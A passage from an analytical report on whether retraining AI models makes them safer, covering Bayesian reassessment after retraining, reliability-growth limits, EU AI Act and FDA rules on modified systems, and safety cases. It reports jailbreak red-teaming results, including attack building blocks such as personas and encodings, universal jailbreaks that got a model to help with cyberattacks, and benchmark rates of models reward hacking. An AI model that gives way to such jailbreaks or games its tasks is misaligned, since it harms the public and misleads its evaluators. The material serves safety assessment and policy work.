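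In a hypothetical case, a developer knows from long use that its model causes a certain harm in 1 session in a million. It is 95% confident that the retrained version is no worse, and cautiously assumes that it would then be exactly as good. The other 5% is the chance that retraining damaged something, in which case the model causes the harm in 1 session in 10,000. Before any tests, the expected rate is

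0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 failures per million sessions,

so a 5% doubt has raised the expected rate almost sixfold.

The developer then runs 3,000 independent test sessions that resemble real use, and none fails. An undamaged version would pass them all with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000 ≈ 0.997, and a damaged one with probability (1 − 10⁻⁴)^3,000 ≈ 0.741. By Bayes' rule, the probability of damage is now

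(0.05 × 0.741) / (0.05 × 0.741 + 0.95 × 0.997) ≈ 0.0376,

and the expected rate is

0.9624 × 1 + 0.0376 × 100 ≈ 4.7 failures per million sessions.

The tests have changed the estimate little, because a damaged version would probably have passed them too. A damaged version would get through 30,000 clean sessions only about 5% of the time, so after that many, the probability of damage is 0.27% and the expected rate is about 1.3 per million.

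The 30,000 clean sessions alone can't support an upper limit below 100 failures per million. Most of the reassurance comes from the old record and the 95% confidence that it applies to the new version. If the developer can't justify the 95%, the figure of 1.3 has little support.

Littlewood and colleagues use a stricter method. For each number of tests, it finds the damaged version's failure rate that gives the worst result, rather than letting the assessor choose that rate. The table applies their method to the example and also shows the results if the doubt is 50%. All figures are expected failures per million sessions.

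| Clean test sessions | 5% doubt, damaged rate of 1 in 10,000 | 5% doubt, worst possible damaged rate | 50% doubt, damaged rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 50,000 | 51 |
| 3,000 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 43 |
| 30,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Without tests, the worst possibility is a version that fails every time. Testing soon rules that out, and the worst remaining possibility is a fault just rare enough for the tests to have missed. After 3,000 tests, such a fault would occur about once in 2,900 sessions.

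No amount of testing can bring the expected failure rate below 1 per million, because the assessor assumed that the new version is at best as good as the old one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this limit no longer applies if the assessor can justify some probability that the old system has no faults. Assigning such a probability may be reasonable for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a model that answers any question a user types.

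Their most surprising result is that a method that seems cautious is optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse starts with everything they believed about the old version's failure rate, then updates those beliefs using the new version's tests.

For example, the old version might be equally likely to fail once or 1,000 times per million sessions. If the assessor starts from the same two possibilities for the new version, 3,000 clean sessions reduce its expected failure rate to about 48 per million. But retraining may have partly repaired the fault, reducing the higher rate from 1,000 to 333 per million. The new version is then at least as safe as the old one in either case, yet its expected failure rate after the same clean tests is about 91 per million. This is because a partly repaired fault causes failures less often, so the tests are more likely to miss it.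 The result matters for jailbreaks because repairs to them are often partial.

#### Where the confidence comes from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no assessor who had put a number on this confidence, but they suggested some starting points. Bug fixes succeed more often than they make things worse, so 50% would be a conservative figure for an ordinary one. Engineers can be much more confident if they leave the old system unchanged and add a monitor or a safety check, although the addition may introduce a design fault of its own.

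Adding a new safeguard classifier in front of unchanged weights is like the added check. The classifier can block harmless requests, but it is unlikely to make the model more willing to help a poisoner. Retraining is like the bug fix, with the further problem that nobody can read the change. More of the operating record therefore still applies after a classifier update than after a retraining. This is a reason to prefer the classifier when either would control the hazard.

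A developer could use its own history to estimate how likely a retraining is to make a particular kind of hazard worse. If 3 of its last 40 retrainings had done so, about 7.5% would be a reasonable starting estimate for the next one. Outsiders can't make this estimate from well-known failures such as the flattering GPT-4o, because they don't know how many retrainings went without incident.

### Whether repeated fixing converges

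Developers retrain their AI models repeatedly and might hope that each round leaves fewer faults than the last. Engineers call this improvement reliability growth. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes models that predict it from the amount of testing. Most such models extrapolate from past failures, which works poorly over long periods. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield instead derived an upper limit that requires only an estimate of the number of faults.

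Their argument starts with a single fault that causes a failure at an average rate of r per session. If the developer removes the fault as soon as it causes a failure, the probability that it is still there after T sessions is e^(−rT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is then

r × e^(−rT).

A very frequent fault contributes almost nothing, because the developer has almost certainly removed it by then. A very rare one contributes little because it seldom causes a failure. To find the worst rate in between, differentiate with respect to r:

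(1 − rT) × e^(−rT) = 0, so r = 1/T.

Substituting this value gives a maximum contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. A system that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(eT).

For 100 faults and 1 million sessions, the limit is

100 / (2.718 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.000037,

or 37 failures per million sessions. Ten times as much use would reduce it to 3.7. The failure rate reaches this limit only if all 100 faults have the worst possible rate, and Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they later derived a less pessimistic one by assuming that the faults' rates follow a particular distribution.

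The original theory was compared with several sets of data. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a new fault, but reliability soon recovered. In records from telephone exchanges, failures became more frequent again after long use, apparently because newly installed exchanges had different configurations or patterns of use.

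The limit assumes that developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, that fixes neither add faults nor change how often the remaining ones cause failures, and that people keep using the software in the same way. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the limit still holds in the long run under moderate departures from these assumptions. Retrained models depart from them much further.

The limit assumes perfect fixes, in which the developer repairs each fault after its first failure. If a fault must cause d failures before the developer repairs it, the limit becomes d times higher. In the example, if misuse went unreported and the developer repaired a fault only after 1,000 failures, the limit would rise from 37 per million to 37,000 per million, or 3.7%.

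Repairs also take time. At a billion conversations a day, a million take place in 86 seconds, while retraining usually takes weeks. A fault that occurs 100 times a day would cause 2,100 more failures during a three-week repair. The theory predicts the failure rate that remains after the repairs, but not the harm people suffer while waiting for them.

**No new faults.** A single bad correction makes little difference in the long run, because the new fault is also likely to appear and be fixed. But a developer that retrains regularly may add faults with every release. If each release adds m faults and stays in service for R sessions, the limit on their combined contribution at the end of the kth release is

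m/(eR) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k).

The sum in brackets keeps growing, though slowly. With 10 new faults per release and a million sessions between releases, the limit is 3.7 failures per million after one release and 10.8 after ten. The original 100 faults would by then contribute at most 3.3, so most of the remaining risk could come from the repairs. This is a worst case, and the actual rate may be much lower. Still, the theory no longer guarantees that continued fixing reduces the failure rate, and releasing more often raises the limit.

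Retraining may also change the rates at which old faults occur. A harmful answer that appeared only in response to a rare phrase may become common in the next version. If retraining changed all the rates, none of the use of earlier versions would count towards T.

**Steady use.** Bishop and Bloomfield allow for changes in how people use software. The failure rate jumps when people start using it in a new way, then falls again as the developer finds the faults in that use. This describes ordinary users adopting a new product fairly well, but not attackers, who look for the remaining faults on purpose. A jailbreak may occur by accident in one session in a billion, then thousands of times a day once somebody publishes it.

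The theory also needs a finite and reasonably small number of faults. Engineers can estimate the number in a conventional program from its length, but they have no comparable method for a model's weights. Bishop and Bloomfield note that fixing faults would achieve nothing if software contained infinitely many, infinitely small ones. It would achieve almost as little if the number were finite but very large. If a model had a million faults, each causing a failure in 1 in 10 billion sessions, its total failure rate would be 1 in 10,000. A million sessions would reveal about 100 of the faults, and removing those would reduce the failure rate by 0.01%.

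Jailbreaks may well be like this, since an attacker can reword each one in countless ways. But one repair can remove many variants. Peng and colleagues blocked whole families of jailbreaks after seeing one example of each. The loop's convergence then depends on whether developers remove families of jailbreaks faster than retraining and attackers produce new ones. The theory doesn't establish which is faster, so the answer has to come from repeated tests of successive versions.

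### What testers have found in successive versions

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the most encouraging figure. The institute's experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gave the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the increase applied only to certain models and kinds of request. In one of Davies's comparisons, finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reported that jailbreaking recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours.

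The increase makes the first discovery slower, which should deter some attackers. But a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find may take the next person seconds to copy, so the time to discovery isn't a failure rate of the kind in Bishop and Bloomfield's theory. The testers also change. Davies described attackers and defenders as developing together, so a model that takes today's testers seven hours to break may be better defended than one that took testers seven hours a year earlier.

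Fixed benchmarks avoid that problem by using the same methods on every version. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. One of them, PAIR, adapts its prompts to the model's answers.

| Versions | Score against PAIR | Overall jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 5, 75 | 51, 90 |
| Claude 3.5, Claude 4.5 | 41, 96 | 71, 98 |
| Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 | 0, 23, 38 | 47, 73, 78 |

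Every successor in the table scored higher overall than its predecessor, although Grok 4.1 did slightly worse than Grok 4 against requests written in cipher. Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models, scored above 99 and beat Claude 4.5, but the test doesn't cover retraining a downloaded copy to remove its refusals. Grok 4.1 scored 99 against a set of jailbreaks called Jailbroken but far lower against PAIR, an adaptive attack, so it remained vulnerable to attacks of that kind.

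#### Two models that held and two that broke

In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recombined known techniques into new attacks. They collected 67 building blocks, such as personas, invented documents, encodings and follow-up questions. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it obtained usable answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. The last column gives the estimated average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools.

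| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These counts are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers that people identified in a validation sample. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the figures measure how easily the safeguards fail and not how much a terrorist would gain.

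Two of the models withstood all 1,000 random attacks, which means that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work on them. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 could still work. The result is good evidence that these models are much harder to break than the other two, but weak evidence that nobody could break them with the same building blocks.

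Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and at least one of the two models had already failed against skilled testers. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Their article appeared after FAR.AI's results, but the jailbreak may predate those results. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, reports that according to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks UK AISI reported.

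GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have withstood FAR.AI's attacks partly because OpenAI had repaired what earlier testers found. Static attacks may also never have been strong enough to break it. In either case, testers were still finding jailbreaks in the final round before launch. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it continued testing after release.

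Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 and found that expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older model and none in the newer one. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and random search found more of them overall in Grok 4.5. If xAI had set out to fix biology, it succeeded against these attacks, but the improvement didn't extend to chemistry or explosives. An assessor who inferred from the biology result that Grok 4.5 was no worse in general would have been wrong.

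#### A snapshot of agents

Jailbreak tests provide little evidence about harmful actions that nobody requested. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers some of these with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This benchmark has only 25 scenarios, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is hard to attribute to chance.

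Google's larger models did best against prompt injection. A developer's record on one hazard is evidently a poor guide to its record on another. iAfrica also reports that models became easier to misuse for chemical and biological purposes when testers kept attacking them.

Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, although it also tests models privately for developers and built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. A first edition can compare developers but can't show whether any of them is improving. Later editions could show this if Gray Swan runs the same tests on each new model version.

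#### Separating the model from its safeguards

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of retraining. When UK AISI's testers needed 7 hours instead of 10 minutes, they were attacking a newer model that may also have had better classifiers, stricter monitoring and a different system prompt. Davies attributed the gains to investment in safeguards and found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Timm and colleagues likewise credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic had deployed by May 2025 and OpenAI by July 2025. Both accounts suggest that sustained work on a hazard helps, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from changes to the weights.

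A developer could find out whether new weights or new safeguards made a system harder to attack by testing each set of weights, old and new, with each set of safeguards. Suppose equally skilled testers needed 10 minutes to break the old weights with the old safeguards, 6 hours to break the old weights with the new safeguards, and 7 hours to break the new weights with the new safeguards. The new safeguards would then account for most of the improvement. Testing the new weights with the old safeguards would show how well those weights resist attack without the new safeguards. Outside testers usually can't run this experiment because they can access only the finished system, but the developer has the necessary parts if it has kept its old checkpoints and classifiers.

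## When a retrained model counts as a new design

A developer that has kept its old checkpoints can measure how much retraining changed the system. It also has to decide whether the retrained model is still the product it assessed before, because that determines how much of the earlier assessment it can keep. Lawmakers, medical regulators and developers have set quite different thresholds for when a retrained model counts as a new product.

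### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act's most explicit test applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before marketing such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, which predates amendments of July 2026, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

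CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act defines a change as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. CERRE is a European research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which both have an interest in how this definition is interpreted.

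The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, treats the modified system as a new one. However, the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, lets manufacturers keep test results for aspects that a modification does not affect. They may also treat software updates as maintenance if the updates don't affect compliance. This approach resembles an impact analysis under IEC 61508, and retrained weights pose the same difficulty for it, because a provider can keep old results only for aspects it knows the change did not affect.

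In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff then use it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, give it attendance records, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The staff might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. They might lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview even though the code and training data stay the same. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version.

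A retrained frontier model can enter a regulated product in this last way. When the developer updates the model, every business that has built a high-risk system on it may have to decide whether its system needs a new conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including employment, the system's provider carries out the assessment itself, so the company that would pay for a new assessment is often the one that decides whether it is needed. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to make assessments.

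Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, but developers usually update frontier models in separate steps. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, developers collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and then deploy it, and the deployed model doesn't learn from its users. A provider that retrains this way would probably have to rely on the wider wording of the definition and show that it had foreseen or planned the retraining.

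Providers therefore have a reason to plan broadly. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, since a wider scope means fewer reassessments later. But an assessment that listed "retraining to improve safety" as a foreseen change would cover almost any change to the weights while establishing almost nothing about the retrained model. In June 2026, CERRE wrote that the Commission had yet to issue its guidelines on the subject. It suggested that they distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation's oversight, and give examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial.

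According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 to safety components of regulated products. Systems already in service by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This may give their owners another incentive to leave them alone, or to describe each update as minor, even when the update would repair a hazard.

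### The same model throughout its life

The frontier model comes under a different part of the Act. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline for judging whether a change is substantial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run and treat everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model.

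Under an earlier draft, a provider's own modifications could have created a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission chose its broad definition because developers merge weights, compress models and train one model on another's outputs, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

The definition is broad. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for release and cancelled it, but kept its base model for further training. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sold, came from that base, the two are legally the same model.

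The provider still has to assess the later version. For a model with systemic risk, the category that includes the most capable models, the guidelines call for risk assessment throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider that signs the Code of Practice agrees to give the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The provider must update the report when it has reason to think that this explanation no longer holds, for example after further post-training, the addition of tools or a serious incident. If the change is deliberate, the provider must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

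No EU authority or anyone else outside the company has to approve the new version before release. The developer decides that the risks are acceptable, and the Commission can investigate and impose fines afterwards. Under the high-risk rules, only some changes require a new assessment, but here the duty to assess never ends, so a developer gains little by calling a retraining minor.

The European Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. According to its *General FAQ*, that company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations. For a model of fixed size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, or word fragments, used in training. If the original developer used 10 trillion tokens, the other company would have to use about 3.3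 trillion. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would contain about 3 million tokens if each had 500, so the threshold in this example is about a million times higher.

Lawyers have noticed the same problem in practice. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) mentions institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities, with modest datasets and far less compute than the threshold. The threshold measures the compute used in retraining, but safety depends on how the retraining changes the model. Setting the threshold high does spare thousands of small companies from a frontier developer's paperwork.

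The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has examined ways to measure the effect instead. These include comparing the two versions' capability profiles or individual answers, and using proxies based on how the model was altered. Comparing individual answers can reveal much more than comparing scores. If both versions answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly but have no wrong answers in common, their scores are identical even though retraining has changed the outcome on 200 questions. A regulator would still have to decide how many changed answers make a new model, and whether changed answers on dangerous subjects, such as poisons, should count for more.

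### Permission in advance

Medical regulators can settle some of these questions in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan has three parts. In the description of modifications, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. In the modification protocol, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and what results a version must achieve. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another application.

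For software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of an operation, a plan might let the maker recalibrate it twice a year on new records from similar hospitals. The maker could release the new version only if it identified at least 90% of high-risk patients in a held-back sample and did no worse for any age group. A version for children would need a new application even if it identified 99% of high-risk patients, because the plan doesn't cover children.

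The FDA therefore approves limits before the maker knows exactly what it will want to release, when neither side is under pressure from a finished product. The method works best when a change to the device has few important effects and everyone can measure them.

CERRE describes how an approved update to one system can cause problems in others. In its example, a hospital feeds one vendor's risk estimates into a system that advises on anaesthesia and another that raises the alarm when a patient on the ward deteriorates. The alarm system watches high-risk patients more closely. The vendor then recalibrates its software on a larger population, under a change control plan, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But a given score now means something slightly different, and the alarm system may receive inputs outside the range its maker validated. The alarm system could therefore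 become less reliable without being changed itself.

Businesses that build products on a frontier model are in the alarm maker's position, and they often know less about the update. Old evidence can also stop being valid when the model stays the same but its environment changes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which concerns models that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, notes that websites rearrange their pages, software adds permission prompts, and tools change their interfaces. An agent that passed its tests in March may be clicking on a different button in June.

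### When developers reassess their own models

Developers of frontier models have set their own triggers for evaluations in their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists timelines for when and how often to run evaluations among the features these policies share.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when it had accumulated six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The second condition addressed a weakness of testing only at major releases, since many small updates can add up to a large one. According to Saman Samadi's essay on how laboratories present their safety work, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, the current policy relies on recurring Risk Reports, with executive approval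 and external review.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models, incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains, and deployment changes that make an earlier report inapplicable. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. The stricter process OpenAI described in November 2026 adds fixed review points before internal use and before external release. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the company deploys a model that has reached a critical capability level, and an internal governance body judges whether the case is adequate.

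Most of these triggers focus on capability because they are meant to identify models that have become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. But retraining a model for safety can weaken a safeguard without adding any capability, as when GPT-6.2 Astra lost some resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI found that regression because it runs a broad set of tests on its major releases, which is more than a capability trigger alone would require.

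In all three companies, the final decision belongs to people whose employer wants to release the model. External reviewers can expose a poor decision but can't veto it. IEC 61508 also allows internal assessors, but for the most serious hazards it calls for much greater independence from the developers.

### Safety cases that a change can reopen

A safety case links each claim to particular evidence, so when something changes, the developer can look up which claims relied on it. This can make the decision about whether a retrained model counts as a new design less dependent on a general trigger. It requires people to keep revising the safety case, and researchers call such a case dynamic or continuous.

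In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its system answers at most 10 in every 10,000 requests for help with a poison. This claim depends on two others, that the classifier stops 99% of such requests and that the model refuses 95% of those the classifier misses. If both are true, 100 of 10,000 requests pass the classifier and the model answers 5 of them, which is within the limit of 10. Each supporting claim has a live indicator, such as a weekly measurement on new attacks.

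The developer then retrains the model to correct its flattery. The 95% figure came from tests on the old checkpoint, so it no longer supports the claim about the new model, though the figure for the classifier may still hold. New tests show that the model refuses only 80% of the requests the classifier misses. It would now answer 20 in every 10,000 requests, so the main claim fails even though the developer didn't intend to change how the model handles poisons. A discovery after release can also invalidate the main claim without any retraining. If a new jailbreak defeats both layers, attackers who use it get an answer every time, and the assumption that the layers fail separately no longer holds.

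UK AISI gives a similar example of a team responding to a jailbreak posted on social media. If the safety case already allowed for jailbreaks of that kind, the team may conclude that the existing safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it has to strengthen them. The safety case lets the team compare the incident with the developer's assumptions at release, which can prevent both panic and complacency.

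*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "continuous-evolution pattern" for systems that developers keep changing. The pattern combines regression tests, incident trends and indicators linked to claims, and each item of evidence has a timestamp and a link to earlier versions. Developers may also argue that a new version is as safe as the last one, but this argument needs a fixed baseline as well. If a developer accepts any version whose failure rate is at most 5% above its predecessor's, ten releases could all pass and still raise the rate by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

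A harder problem is to decide how far a change spreads through the argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines such as robots and cars, distinguishes two situations. If an updated component still keeps to its interface contract, meaning the behaviour that other components rely on, engineers may need to re-examine only that component. If the boundary between components has moved, several later claims may no longer hold. The agenda treats how to tell these situations apart as a research question. In the poison example, even the classifier's 99% might no longer hold if the classifier checks answers as well as requests and the retrained model phrases its answers differently.

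*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers a simpler approach, which is to build a buffer into the safety case. Its illustrative case allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and the software around the model, and for additional training up to about 10% of the pre-training compute. Once a developer exceeds the buffer, it must prepare a new case. This rule is easy to check and suits an argument that the model is too weak to do serious harm, because large gains in ability tend to need a lot of training or time. It suits an argument that the model will behave well much less, because training on 6,000 examples can invalidate that argument.

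#### The engineers' objection

Some safety engineers think that frontier developers have adopted the safety case without the work that makes it useful. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most safety cases proposed for frontier AI justify a single decision to deploy, on the grounds that tests found nothing unacceptable. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument for its safety.

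They also criticise how some of the arguments work. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence alone, and doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. Without that explanation, nobody can tell which results retraining the model has undermined. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a document confirms a decision that people have already made.

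Their criticism is strongest when applied to choices made before testing. If a developer could reduce a biological hazard by leaving certain documents out of pre-training, a safety case that begins with the finished model will leave out that option. For the same reason, a developer that retrains after every incident should ask why its process keeps producing the fault.

The comparison with aircraft engines is less convincing as a guide to what developers can do now. An engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade from its shape and material. A frontier developer can record its data and rewards, but it can't reliably predict from them how the model will behave, so it has to rely more on tests. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, even in established industries, and that critics think they can give false assurance. Ryan Greenblatt,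 an AI safety researcher, would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence rather than constructing an argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, so the disagreement may be more about the written document than about the work developers should do.

### Redesign, maintenance or patching

These rules do not settle whether a retrained model is a new design for engineering purposes. Even if two versions legally count as the same model so that duties continue without a gap, an engineer can still refuse to apply any test results from one to the other.

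One reason to treat a retrained model as a new design is that retraining changes weights that every behaviour depends on. The experiments on insecure code showed that it can affect behaviour unrelated to the subject of the training, so no impact analysis can list the affected functions beforehand. The requirements change too. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy until the flattering GPT-4o reached its users, and the incident led to a new requirement as well as the model's withdrawal. An engineer who changes both the specification and the implementation would normally call the result a new design.

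There are also good reasons to treat changes made after release as maintenance. Many repairs, such as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, leave the weights unchanged. Versions stay fixed between releases, so an evaluation applies to a specific model until the next update. The goals can also stay the same, as when a prohibition on helping with biological weapons remains in force after one checkpoint replaces another. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* counts retraining as maintenance in this broad sense, but defines the purpose of maintenance as preserving the validity of earlier safety gains. Retraining that loses those gains would then be failed maintenance, and the developer still has to find out whether it has lost them.

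Treating every retraining as a complete redesign can also leave people exposed for longer. Suppose that a full reassessment would delay a repair by six weeks, during which the original fault causes 100 failures a day, or 4,200 in all. Suppose also that a faster release might contain a regression that the full assessment would have caught, and that the regression would cause 1,000 failures a day for 30 days before anybody noticed. If all the failures are equally harmful, the fast release is better only if the chance of such a regression is below

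4,200 / 30,000 = 14%.

If a temporary classifier blocks 90% of the original failures during the wait, only 420 occur, and the break-even chance falls to 1.4%. A developer that can contain a hazard without changing the weights therefore has much less justification for rushing a retraining.

A third view is that the loop resembles security patching. Software companies repair flaws throughout a product's life, often under pressure from attackers, and nobody regards each patch as a new operating system. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. According to CERRE, the assessment under the Commission's draft guidance on that law depends on whether an update gives attackers new openings or methods, and whether it makes known risks more or less likely or serious. Fable 5's classifier would probably count as routine under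 this test, since it made a known attack less likely. For a retraining, the developer can't answer the same questions until it has trained and tested the new version, because changes to weights can't be read the way a security engineer reads the lines that a patch changes.

We can compare these views using IEC 61508, because its modification procedure has engineers determine which lifecycle phase they must return to. The standard doesn't mention any of the four changes below, so the table is an interpretation. In the standard, "realisation" is the phase in which engineers design and build the safety system, including its software.

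| Change | Earliest phase to re-enter | Reason | What the developer can probably keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt for an existing rule | Realisation | The requirement stands, but its implementation changes | Hazard analysis, requirements, tests of the classifiers alone |
| Classifier update for a known hazard | Realisation | As above, in a separate component | Hazard analysis, requirements, tests of the model alone |
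| Safety retraining of the weights | Hazard and risk analysis | Any behaviour may change, including those with no requirement | Requirements that the new analysis confirms, test methods, records of what users ask for |
| New base model | Concept | New abilities can create new uses and new hazards | Test methods, knowledge of users and attackers |

After re-entering a phase, the developer repeats the later ones, so even a new prompt needs regression tests and validation of the complete system. Depending on its content, a change may also have to go back to an earlier phase than the table suggests. A system prompt that tells the model to use a payment tool for the first time creates new ways to cause harm, so it goes back to hazard analysis even if it is only one sentence long. A classifier for a subject the developer has never restricted needs a new safety requirement.

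All four changes are modifications in IEC's sense, not maintenance. The maintenance view is still right that a change to a prompt or classifier can leave most of the safety argument intact.

The third row is the most open to dispute. Someone who considers retraining maintenance could place safety retraining under realisation, like the slow software filter in the blade's interlock, where the requirement was sound and the engineers corrected a faulty implementation. That would be reasonable if the developer could show that the retraining affected only the intended behaviour. The developer can't show this in advance, and the GPT-4o update illustrates what happens when a developer looks only at behaviours already on its list. The returning engineers would review the old hazard analysis, ask which hazards the new data or rewards might create, explore the candidate model for unexpected behaviour,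 and keep the parts of the analysis that still hold. With a new base model, they would also have to reconsider what the product is for and who might misuse it.

A change control plan like the FDA's fits the first two rows well. A developer could get approval to adjust a classifier's threshold within a stated range, as long as the classifier still blocked 99% of fresh attacks and at most 2% of harmless requests. The people responding to a new jailbreak could then act within hours. Any change outside those limits would go to a full review. Outside assessors could take their time approving the plan, which would protect the public better than asking them to approve each emergency repair overnight.

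For retraining, the plan would have to set its limits by test results, because nobody can set them by listing which parts of the model may change. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed under such a plan, because it did well on the measured tests and the plan would not have counted the expert testers' doubts. Developers can still use agreed limits to reject a retrained model, but before accepting one they also need to reassess the hazards and give somebody the authority to stop the release over a fault that no limit covers.

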